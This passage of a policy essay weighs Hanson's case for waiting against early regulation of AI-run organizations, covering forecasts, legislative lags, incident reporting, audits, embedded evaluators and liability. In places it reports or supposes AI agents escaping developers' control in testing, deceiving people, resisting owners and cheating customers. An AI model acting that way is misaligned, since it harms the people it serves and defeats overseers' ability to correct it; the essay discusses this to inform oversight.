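As Hanson expected, people have learned a lot as AI has grown, but some of that knowledge goes out of date quickly. OpenAI's reassuring finding about written reasoning came only six months before Astra. By contrast, the fastest response among the historical cases took five years, from Enron's creation of Chewco in 1997 to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. OpenAI says that tests that seem realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and that evidence that justified confidence in one model may not be enough for its successor. A regulator who waits for settled knowledge of AI motives could therefore wait through many generations of models.

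Other things can be learned only once a model is widely used. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in a million tasks. There is only a 5 percent chance that this will happen in a simulation of 54,000 tasks, about the size of OpenAI's. If customers then give the model 10 million tasks a day, it will happen about ten times on the first day. OpenAI acknowledges that it may have to observe models for a long time to detect rare failures. It uses auditing agents to search for them before release, which helps when the agents can work out how to provoke a failure. Failures that appear only when thousands of agents from different firms interact would be much harder to provoke in advance.

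Insiders may also learn about the design and motives of future AI long before anyone else does. Hsu and Arnesen could compare tests with real use because OpenAI has records of its customers' work. OpenAI published the result, but no outsider could have produced it without those records. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not make AI more capable by making it harder to scrutinize. A rule giving independent researchers access to such records would be useful under almost any design, and would let outsiders learn while they waited.

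Knowing little about future AI can also be a reason for its developers to wait. Exame reports that Pachocki has proposed limiting the progress of models until developers have more reliable ways to supervise them. If all the leading companies did that, researchers would have more time to study each generation of models before the next replaced it, and Hanson's advice to outsiders would be safer to follow.

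## Should outsiders worry now, or can they wait?

Hanson's advice to wait depends heavily on his view that advanced AI is far away. In *An Outside View of AI Control* (2017), he estimated that AI able to do nearly every job was several centuries away, unless brain emulation came first. After interviewing him, Bergal suspected that such long timelines explain much of his disagreement with people who want to start early (*Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, 2019).

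### Hanson's dates since 2017

In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson expected human-level AI to take at least a century and perhaps several. Later, when GPT-3 was in the news, he gave a median estimate of about 2150 in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* He was "pretty sure" that it wouldn't come within thirty years and said he would happily bet on that. In July 2024 he debated Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about the danger of AI. According to *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, Hanson thought it plausible that people would still do some jobs better than AI in 2100. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira put his own probability of doom at around 50 percent and Hanson's at below 1 percent.

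In 1983, as a physics student, Hanson read about some impressive AI demonstrations and mistakenly concluded that human-level AI was near. He left for Silicon Valley, where he did AI research for nine years. He now thinks such demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950 and that people are bad at judging how far away human-level AI is. He prefers to track how much income AI earns. Human workers earn far more than machines do for their owners, machines earn far more than computers, and computers earn far more than AI. He thinks the time to worry about AI displacing people is when AI's share of income is high. When he wrote, it was low and rising very slowly.

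A low share of pay going to AI is reassuring only while it rises slowly. Suppose outsiders decide to act when the share reaches 10 percent. They have thirty years before it reaches 80 percent if it doubles every ten years, but only three if it doubles every year. Congress took less than thirty years to pass its first law on each of railways, trusts and holding companies.

Hanson's case also depends on AI progressing in small steps. He told AI Impacts that if human-level AI could arrive in a single leap at any time, with an average wait of two centuries, the chance would be half a percent each year. He called that "pretty high" and thought it would justify doing something. But if progress is steady and researchers are only halfway after seventy years, they are much less likely to finish in the next five years than if the chance were the same every year.

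### What outsiders gain by waiting

Hanson restated his argument in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (June 2022), saying that money invested now will pay for far more analysis later. At 5 percent a year after inflation, $1 million grows to about $132 million in a century but only $1.6 million in a decade. Saving therefore helps much more if AI is a century away than if it is ten years away.

Later work will probably also be better aimed. In the AI Impacts interview, Hanson said it would make sense to start building a field of experts only when the time left before they were needed was about as long as the field would take to build. In *AI risk, again*, Hanson (2023) compared preparing for AI now to preparing in the year 1500 for twentieth-century organizations and weapons. He advised people to save most of their resources for later or to improve control of the organizations that exist now, for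 example with decision markets, in which people bet on what each possible decision would lead to.

Hanson also repeated that one firm's loss of control over its AI would put other firms in no special danger. He thought liability insurance would be enough for cars, planes and other machines that can hurt bystanders. But insurance helps victims only if somebody bought it before the accident, and a poorly funded company may have no reason to buy it unless the law requires it. Hanson's remedy may therefore need legislators to act early.

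Warning or regulating too early can also do harm. Hanson worried in 2019 that if people warned of the danger long before it was acute, the public would learn to dismiss such warnings as fearmongering. In 2023 he argued that regulation inspired by nightmare scenarios had blocked most of nuclear power's potential for seventy years, and he feared something similar would happen with AI.

His more recent post *This Too Shall Pass* creates a problem for his savings plan, though it gives no date for AI. Hanson looked at ten past civilizations, including Rome, the Maya and Han China, and found a median decline of more than 80 percent over about two and a half centuries. He predicts a similarly large fall for today's connected world within the next few centuries. Ten cases is a small sample, and those civilizations were very different from a global industrial economy. But if he is right, a fund set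 up now to control AI in 2150 could lose most of its value before anyone spends it, and the courts and governments he hopes to strengthen could decline too.

### What his critics answered

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to the 2023 post, accepts that people in 1500 could have done little about the weapons and organizations of the twentieth century, but says they did not expect to face, within a decade or two, something far more intelligent than themselves that might wipe them out if they failed to control it. It also objects to Hanson's reliance on historical trends. To find out whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would kill everyone on Earth, it argues, one would study the effects of the explosion, not how long past economic changes took.

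Hanson replied in the comments that his critic had offered no other basis for estimating how fast AI would develop. That is a reasonable complaint, but his own basis is weak because he models economic history as three eras of growth (hunting, farming and industry), which gives him very few transitions to predict the next one from.

On those trends, he expects the shift to an AI economy to take roughly a decade, which he considers plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal problems. Engineers might well notice a problem in that time, but of the five historical forms of organization, only Enron's special purpose entities got a national law within ten years. Hanson asked in 2022 why early work would be especially valuable if AI doesn't advance in sudden leaps. Part of the answer is that even smooth progress over ten years can be too fast for a legislature that takes twenty to act.

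Hanson's essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) put the probability of foom at much less than 1 percent. A commenter on the essay objected that people who wait to learn more may miss their "first critical try", meaning that the first serious failure might leave nobody able to correct it. This objection is strong where a failure would be final, but weaker for an AI-run shop or lender, because society can survive many bad ones while it learns to regulate them.

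Daniel Kokotajlo replied with a story about gradual change. In 1500, European traders reach an imaginary island, Atlantis, whose people forbid themselves to learn how European technology works. The Atlanteans hire Europeans as servants and craftsmen, and later as managers and inventors. By 1800, Europeans outnumber them a hundred to one and run nearly the whole economy. The Europeans never invaded, but Kokotajlo thought the Atlanteans should have been afraid long before 1800.

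Hanson doubted the story's implication that AIs would unite against people. Kokotajlo had also compared humans facing AI to horses facing humans, and Hanson pointed out that humans did not start out serving particular horses. That is a good reply to the fear that AIs will attack, but the Atlanteans could lose control of the island's businesses without an attack, because they would no longer understand them.

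In the same discussion, Hanson gave what may be his best argument. Even if AI might arrive within a few decades, he argued, people who want to start now need something useful to do, and it has to be a better use of their money than investing it.

### Why some work has to start early

David Collingridge described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it has become slow and expensive. Hanson agrees that late changes are slow and expensive, but he thinks society can still make them if control matters enough.

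Who is right depends on how fast the cost of a ban rises. Suppose a new kind of company has ten unusual features, and nobody knows which one will turn out to be harmful. While the companies are new, banning each feature costs 10, so banning all ten costs 100. If legislators wait until they know which feature does the harm, thousands of firms will depend on it and banning it will cost 80. Waiting then costs less, leaving aside the harm done in the meantime. If the later ban would cost 300, banning all ten at the start costs less, even though nine of those bans are mistakes.

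Collingridge favoured choosing technologies that stay easy to correct. If legislators could keep all ten features easy to change for a cost of 20, they could wait and then ban the harmful one for 10, spending only 30 in total.

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), by the philosopher Toby Ord, examines when work on a risk is most useful. Ord agreed with Hanson that it is hard to predict far ahead what will help, so most research on a specific risk should come fairly late. But he thought people should start early on setting a direction, improving their skills and attracting others to the work. He also pointed out that some work consists of steps that people must do in order.

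Much of the response lag is of this last kind, which weakens the argument for saving money. A legislature has to draft and vote on a law, officials have to write detailed rules, and companies may then challenge them in court. A hundred times as much money would have paid for more lawyers, but it would not have shortened the utility holding companies' eleven years of appeals to a few weeks.

Ord still thinks uncertainty is not a good reason for inaction. The summary of a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, lists "Treating 'we don't know' as permission to carry on as usual" as a mistake people make.

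Economists have studied the related question of how fast society should adopt a technology that may do irreversible harm. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models a technology that makes many industries more productive but might turn out to be dangerous. In the model, society learns about the danger over time, and some industries may be unable to go back to the old technology. The best policy under these assumptions is to adopt the new technology slowly at first and faster later. If the damage grows in proportion to the productivity gains, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Firms that don't bear all the damage adopt the technology too quickly, and a rule that treats every industry alike usually can't fully correct this.

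A simpler example shows why irreversibility matters. Suppose AI management would save a group of hospitals $10 million in the coming year but has a 10 percent chance of causing $200 million in permanent harm, and a year of study would reveal whether it would cause that harm. Starting now would save $10 million but add an expected loss of $20 million, so the hospitals should wait. If they could switch back at the first sign of trouble and limit the harm to $50 million, the expected loss would be only $5 million, and they should start now.

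Acemoglu and Lensman's result supports having firms delay adopting a technology, whereas Hanson recommends that the people who would restrain those firms wait. The two could conflict. If outsiders wait to make rules while firms adopt AI as fast as they like, the technology may become hard to give up before anybody knows how dangerous it is. But if people learn about the dangers mainly by using AI, as Hanson believes, slower adoption would also slow that learning.

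### A rule for when to begin

Outsiders should start worrying when the years until a new form of organization arrives (*T*) are no more than the response lag (*L*) plus a safety margin (*M*), or *T* ≤ *L* + *M*. If a form is 40 years away, the lag is 20 years and the margin is 5, they can wait another 15 years. Hanson could probably accept this rule, since it closely resembles his own view about when to build up a field of experts.

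The margin is needed because the other two numbers are uncertain. Historical lags before a first national law ranged from 5 to 26 years, and early preparation might not have removed the part of the lag before outsiders knew what the organizations were doing.

The rule gives a starting date but doesn't establish whether starting then is worthwhile. In a purely illustrative case, starting early uses 1 more unit of resources than waiting. If the new organizations catch society unprepared, society loses 100 units, 40 of which an early response would have saved. At a 5 percent chance of being caught unprepared, starting early prevents an expected loss of 2 units (5 percent of 40), more than the 1 extra unit it uses. At a 0.5 percent chance, it prevents an expected loss of only 0.2 units, so waiting is better. The two options are equal at 2.5 percent.

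Each of these figures can change the answer. If outsiders know so little that an early response would remove only 10 percent of the loss, acting isn't worthwhile even at a 5 percent chance, because it prevents an expected loss of 0.5 at a cost of 1. If the loss is 10,000 instead of 100, the expected benefit of acting is 20 times the cost even at a 0.5 percent chance. Hanson complains that worriers use this kind of reasoning to justify large cuts in AI progress on the basis of tiny risks. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies that most of them believe the risk is at least 5 percent, which isn't tiny.

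The chance of being caught unprepared depends on how long preparation takes, as well as on when AI arrives. If a law takes ten years to put into effect, starting in 2031 instead of 2026 means it will be ready in 2041 instead of 2036. That delay does damage only if the dangerous organizations arrive between 2036 and 2041. Starting earlier would make no difference if they arrived in 2029, before either law was ready, or in 2060, when either would already be in effect. People who expect AI very soon therefore have little reason to begin a ten-year project, but a strong reason to look for measures that take one or two years.

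A commenter on the forum post *Broad Timelines* argues that most people should focus on the possibility that AI arrives soon. The commenter's reasons are that few others are preparing for an early arrival, that it is easier to plan for because the world will have changed less by then, and that it would be more dangerous. This is good advice for someone choosing a personal project, but a legislature can prepare for both early and late dates.

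### How forecasts stood in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, has forecast some of the fastest AI progress. In its scenario *AI 2027* (2025), AI takes over most AI research in 2027. According to a later review, AI had by then sped up research only 17 percent as much as the project had predicted, though the leading AI companies had 80 percent of the predicted revenue. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (April 2026) estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. If that continued for two years, AI could complete tasks roughly 40 to 64 times as long.

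The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts expects much slower progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median date was 2050. Together, these figures imply a roughly 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050. The definition is demanding, since the AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

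Other forecasts fall in between. *My AI Opinions* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. It defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge work jobs. This definition is easier to satisfy than the institute's. Ord thinks "transformative" AI is likely about a decade away but stresses that the range of plausible dates is wide.

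Applying the rule to these forecasts gives very different starting dates. The table uses a short lag of 5 years and a long one of 26, each with a margin of 5 years.

| Forecast | Central date | Start with the short lag | Start with the long lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| *My AI Opinions* | 2034 | Now | Now |
| *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* | About 2036 | Now | Now |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, if AGI arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2040 | Now |
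| Hanson | About 2150 | 2140 | 2119 |

With the long lag, even the slow panel's date is close enough to justify starting now. Hanson's date is the only one that lets outsiders wait whichever lag they use. But a central date doesn't show the chance of an early arrival, which matters more for the cost comparison. *My AI Opinions* gives AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving between 2034 and 2045. If that chance is spread evenly, about 11 percentage points fall between 2036 and 2041, when the five-year delay in the law would do damage. People who agree about these dates can still disagree about whether to act, because they may differ on how often such arrivals would lead to the large loss. If half did, the chance of being caught unprepared would be between 5 and 6 percent, and starting now would be worthwhile. If only one in ten did, the chance would be about 1 percent, and it wouldn't.

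Much of the disagreement about dates concerns how much AI will speed up AI research. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a blog post from November 2026, summarizes both sides. METR guessed, using data that are not public, that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of a recent acceleration in progress at Anthropic. The writer Ramez Naam argued that AI can still automate only short pieces of research, and that each further gain needs much more computing power and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas concluded that new ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find.

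Expert opinion has also changed direction several times. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, the first reasoning models made early AGI dates popular in late 2024 and early 2025, scepticism returned later in 2025, and in early 2026 many experts suddenly predicted that an intelligence explosion was imminent. A legislature that started and stopped work with each change would struggle to finish a law.

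Some people in the industry and in politics now want action within months. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that what humanity does "over the next year" will have great consequences, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. Both men know the technology well, but their deadlines are hard to check.

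### New organizations can arrive before human-level AI

These forecasts are all about what AI will be able to do, but outsiders also need to know when organizations will change, which could happen much earlier or later. Standard Oil's lawyers created its trust by using an old legal device in a new way, without any new technology. Delaware could likewise create AI-run companies by passing a law, whether or not the AI agents were good at business.

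An organization can also become hard for outsiders to control before AI can do every job. Suppose a lender has AI agents process applications, collect debts and answer complaints, but still employs twenty people to negotiate with investors. Its AI wouldn't meet the forecasters' definitions of AGI because it can't do the negotiators' jobs. But if the lender began to cheat its borrowers, the clerks who might have noticed and told a journalist would already be gone. Luna, the agent that runs the San Francisco shop, hired people for the work it couldn't do.

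80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists AI's continuing difficulty running a business among its evidence about timelines. This difficulty is a good reason to doubt that AI-run firms will soon dominate the economy, but owners can keep such firms going at a loss, as Andon Labs does with its shop.

The *T* in the rule is already zero for small AI-run businesses, but it is unknown, and may be decades, for a large firm that needs almost no people. Hanson could fairly answer that today's small businesses do little damage and that society has time to learn from them. But he also says that people learn to control systems mainly by watching real ones, and outsiders can now watch the shops, cafés and online businesses that agents run. His argument therefore no longer supports waiting to study AI-run businesses, though it still supports leaving rules about merged AI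 minds for later.

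## Which precautions lose value if they are delayed?

If rules about merged AI minds can wait, outsiders still have to decide which precautions can't. A precaution worth starting early should pass three tests. It should restore something that an existing restraint needs, such as evidence or a person to sue. It should be useful whatever form AI takes. And delay should make it more expensive or impossible, since otherwise outsiders could save their money, as Hanson advises.

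| Measure | What it restores | Does it depend on AI's design? | What delay costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Conduct that outsiders can see | Hardly | Early records disappear, so nobody can tell whether incidents are increasing |
| Disclosure of AI used inside laboratories | The same, before a product goes on sale | A little | Officials may learn of a change only after the staff have gone |
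| Protection for employees who report wrongdoing | Human cooperation | No | Fewer employees remain to protect |
| Independent audit | Honest tests and records | Somewhat, because methods change with the models | Auditors take years to train |
| A named human for each AI agent or company | A responsible party | No | Founders leave before anyone records who they are |
| Liability with compulsory insurance | Something to lose | Hardly | Victims of early accidents go unpaid |
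| Detailed rules for structures nobody has built | Unknown | Entirely | Little |

### Reporting incidents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 has the same limit, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027*. New York and Illinois both shorten the limit to 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In New York, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe so, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Members of the public can also report suspected incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* lists maximum penalties of $1 million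 for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

A California lawsuit suggests how much outsiders miss when disclosure is voluntary. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If those figures are right, OpenAI's public statements covered at most about a third of the incidents. Nobody has proved the allegations, and some of the incidents may have been too minor for any reporting law to cover. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that it had been transparent and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory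 has found.

If a reporting duty starts late, officials also lack counts from earlier years. Suppose they receive 40 reports in 2030. If they received 10 in 2028 and 20 in 2029, they know that reports are doubling every year. If 2030 is the first year of reporting, they can't tell whether things are getting worse, and developers may have deleted the records that would show it. States could also make better use of the reports they get by exchanging confidential ones through a platform financial regulators already have, as Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*.

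But these laws have a large gap for AI-run organizations. New York's law covers companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that buying an ordinary AI application doesn't automatically make a business subject to the developer rules. So Andon Labs probably wouldn't have to report what Luna does in its shop, nor would a lender whose agents had started cheating borrowers. Legislators could extend the reporting duty to businesses whose agents can spend large sums or fire people without approval.

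### AI at work inside the laboratories

Until recently, outside testers mostly examined a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the trouble began much earlier in development. Laboratories also use models internally, often long before they sell them. During that time, much of the risk depends on the laboratory's own procedures, such as whether it monitors the model everywhere it works.

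New York will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to send officials a quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries will give outsiders some view of what happens inside AI laboratories before products reach customers. But a laboratory could let a model take over most of its planning and omit this from the summary if it did not consider the change a catastrophic risk. OpenAI's counts of agent workdays are more informative about such a change, but the company publishes them voluntarily and could stop.

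Developers have some reason to resist fuller disclosure. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of computing power and training are commercially sensitive. Confidential reports to officials would address much of these concerns, but voters and journalists would then have to trust the officials.

### Protecting employees while there are employees

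In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Both had co-written the 2025 paper on monitoring models' written reasoning. OpenAI disputes their account, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. That fear would keep information from outsiders even if it were unfounded.

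California and Illinois require protections for employees who raise safety concerns. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reports and whistleblowers, according to Tam's *United States*. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that New York's attorney general created a unit on 17 November to enforce AI laws, and that her office has encouraged people who work in AI to submit complaints. Employers can reasonably object that a leaked training method might help a rival or a criminal. A law can address most of this objection by protecting reports to a regulator but not the publication of trade secrets.

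Of all the measures in the table, this protection has the clearest deadline, because its value falls as AI replaces staff. Suppose thirty people know about a dangerous shortcut, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it. A law that doubles each person's chance to 4 percent raises the chance that somebody reports it from about 45 to 71 percent. If only five people know, the same law raises it from about 10 to 18 percent.

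### Auditors and embedded evaluators

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The law requires an independent audit of the largest developers' safety practices every year, starting in 2028. The bill passed with broad support (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*).

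California regulates the auditors instead. Two laws signed in September, SB 813 and AB 1405, require anyone who sells audits of compliance with the state's AI laws to register, starting in January 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have interests that would be expected to impair their objectivity, and they must keep their reports for ten years. They can also apply for a voluntary state credential. Nine days after signing the laws, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to meet some of the deadlines about a year sooner. But no developer has to get an audit, although getting one may reduce its liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

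Audits need an early start because they take a long time to set up. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, but the office that will enforce it didn't make its first full-time hire until September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A state that waited for a disaster before passing an audit law would probably wait another two years for the first audit.

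The European Commission already has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has allowed it to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and order developers to withdraw them. It can also fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The American federal government relies on promises from AI companies. Six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, and President Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The White House added deadlines on 3 December, and the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim to" have a board committee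 review their compliance by the January deadline, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports. The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law.

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further by letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR may question them in public. Only four months earlier, METR needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff to publish its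 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can use some of the same internal material as OpenAI's researchers, including unfinished models, source code and training data. The arrangements are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will stay for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stay of six weeks.

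OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators the kind of access employees have. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in an NPR report that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat (republished by HeadTopics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but also thinks it falls short of Altman's promise.

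Apollo did win the right to disclose the limits it worked under. That makes it harder for OpenAI to advertise an audit of a few chosen records the way the waste haulier in the earlier example could.

Independence is a harder problem, because both companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic also works with Accenture, which it pays directly, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argued against such commercial ties. Arthur Andersen's fees from Enron are a good reason to take the letter seriously. California's independence rule might exclude an auditor with ties like Accenture's, but it will cover only audits of compliance with state law.

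Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. No law currently requires either company to act on them. But even weak pilots can teach auditors how to examine a laboratory, and Illinois will need people with that experience in 2028.

### A person who has to answer

Audits do little for victims who can't find anyone to hold responsible. A legislature could require a named human for every AI agent that can sign contracts or spend money, and for every company that such an agent runs. This person would need the power to stop the agent and a legal duty to use that power. Delaware's draft requires only a named member, and during the trial that member must be a company.

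People who want businesses to run at machine speed would probably oppose the rule. They would have a point if the named person had to approve every deal, but the rule need not require that. A more serious problem is that the person may be a figurehead. Somebody could sign for 10,000 companies at $50 a year each, collect $500,000 and watch none of them. Legislators could cap the number of companies per person, or make the person pay some of the damages when nobody was watching the company.

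The rule has to apply when a company starts. If a founder hands a company over to an agent and resigns, as in Bayern's method, there may be nobody left to name when a law is passed five years later.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

A named person may still be too poor to pay for the harm. Many countries solve this problem for drivers by requiring insurance, and Hanson's *Foom Liability* (2023) suggests something similar for AI. Owners would be strictly liable for harm their AI causes and would have to insure against it. The proposal would also multiply the damages for each of several warning signs that contributed to the harm, such as the AI improving itself, deceiving people or resisting its owners. If each sign doubled the damages, an AI that did $1 million of harm with three of the signs present would cost its owner $8 million. Owners and insurers would therefore try to prevent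 even small accidents that looked like the beginning of foom, which matters because nobody may be left to sue after a large one.

Insurers would have trouble pricing coverage for AI accidents because they have little data on them. Incident reports would help. Insurers would also worry about many claims arriving at once. An insurer that covers 1,000 firms for $10 million each can handle ten accidents a year, which would cost it at most $100 million. But if 300 of those firms use the same model and one flaw affects them all, it could owe $3 billion. To limit that risk, the insurer might refuse to cover firms that use the most popular model, or charge them more, which would give some firms a reason to choose other models.

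Outsiders don't always need a new law to sue. Bonta brought the California case under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, four months after the attack on Hugging Face. That is much faster than any of the historical responses, and it supports Hanson's view that existing law can handle new kinds of organization. The penalties may be small, though. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so if a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000. Courts may count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and fix the problem. Unlike OpenAI, a small AI-run company might be hard to find and have little money to pay penalties.

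### What early rules can get wrong

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States, then replaced it before it took effect. According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the new version drops the duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, the annual impact assessments and the duty to report problems to the attorney general within 90 days. Some companies had already spent money on testing programmes to qualify for a legal defence that the new version also drops.

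The replacement law requires companies to tell people when AI materially influences an important decision about them, explain an unfavourable outcome within 30 days, and offer a human review where commercially reasonable. These duties depend much less on how a company manages its AI internally, and they give the affected person something to act on. This fits the historical pattern of broad rules outlasting precise ones. But a federal court has temporarily barred the attorney general from starting to enforce the new law.

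Technology companies also object to different rules in every state. Megan Stokes of the Computer and Communications Industry Association said conflicting state laws would be costly and hurt start-ups, according to CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming*. Her association wants a federal law instead. Members of Congress from both parties have proposed mandatory audits and incident reports, but none of their bills has become law.

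Rules can protect large companies from competition because following them can cost a small company as much as a large one. A $300,000 audit costs 0.03 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $1 billion, but 30 percent for one that brings in $1 million. New York avoids much of this problem by limiting its most demanding duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but this also exempts the small, poorly funded companies that have the least reason to take care. Cheap measures such as a named human and a short incident report suit those companies better than an annual audit.

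### What can wait

Nobody has built a firm run by a million copies of its chief executive, so any legal cap on the number of copies would be a guess. So would detailed rules on how AI minds may merge or which internal languages agents may use. If such structures appear, legislators will be able to see which features cause harm. They lose little by waiting, as long as reporting rules are already in place to alert them.

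Exact technical limits should also stay easy to change. New York's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations may become as outdated as the cap Massachusetts put on company capital in 1851, because developers keep getting more ability from less computing power. A requirement to be able to stop an agent can take effect now. Newsom's September order also raised the possibility of a "kill switch" verified by the government, but engineering standards for such switches can wait until officials have tested some on the agents companies use.
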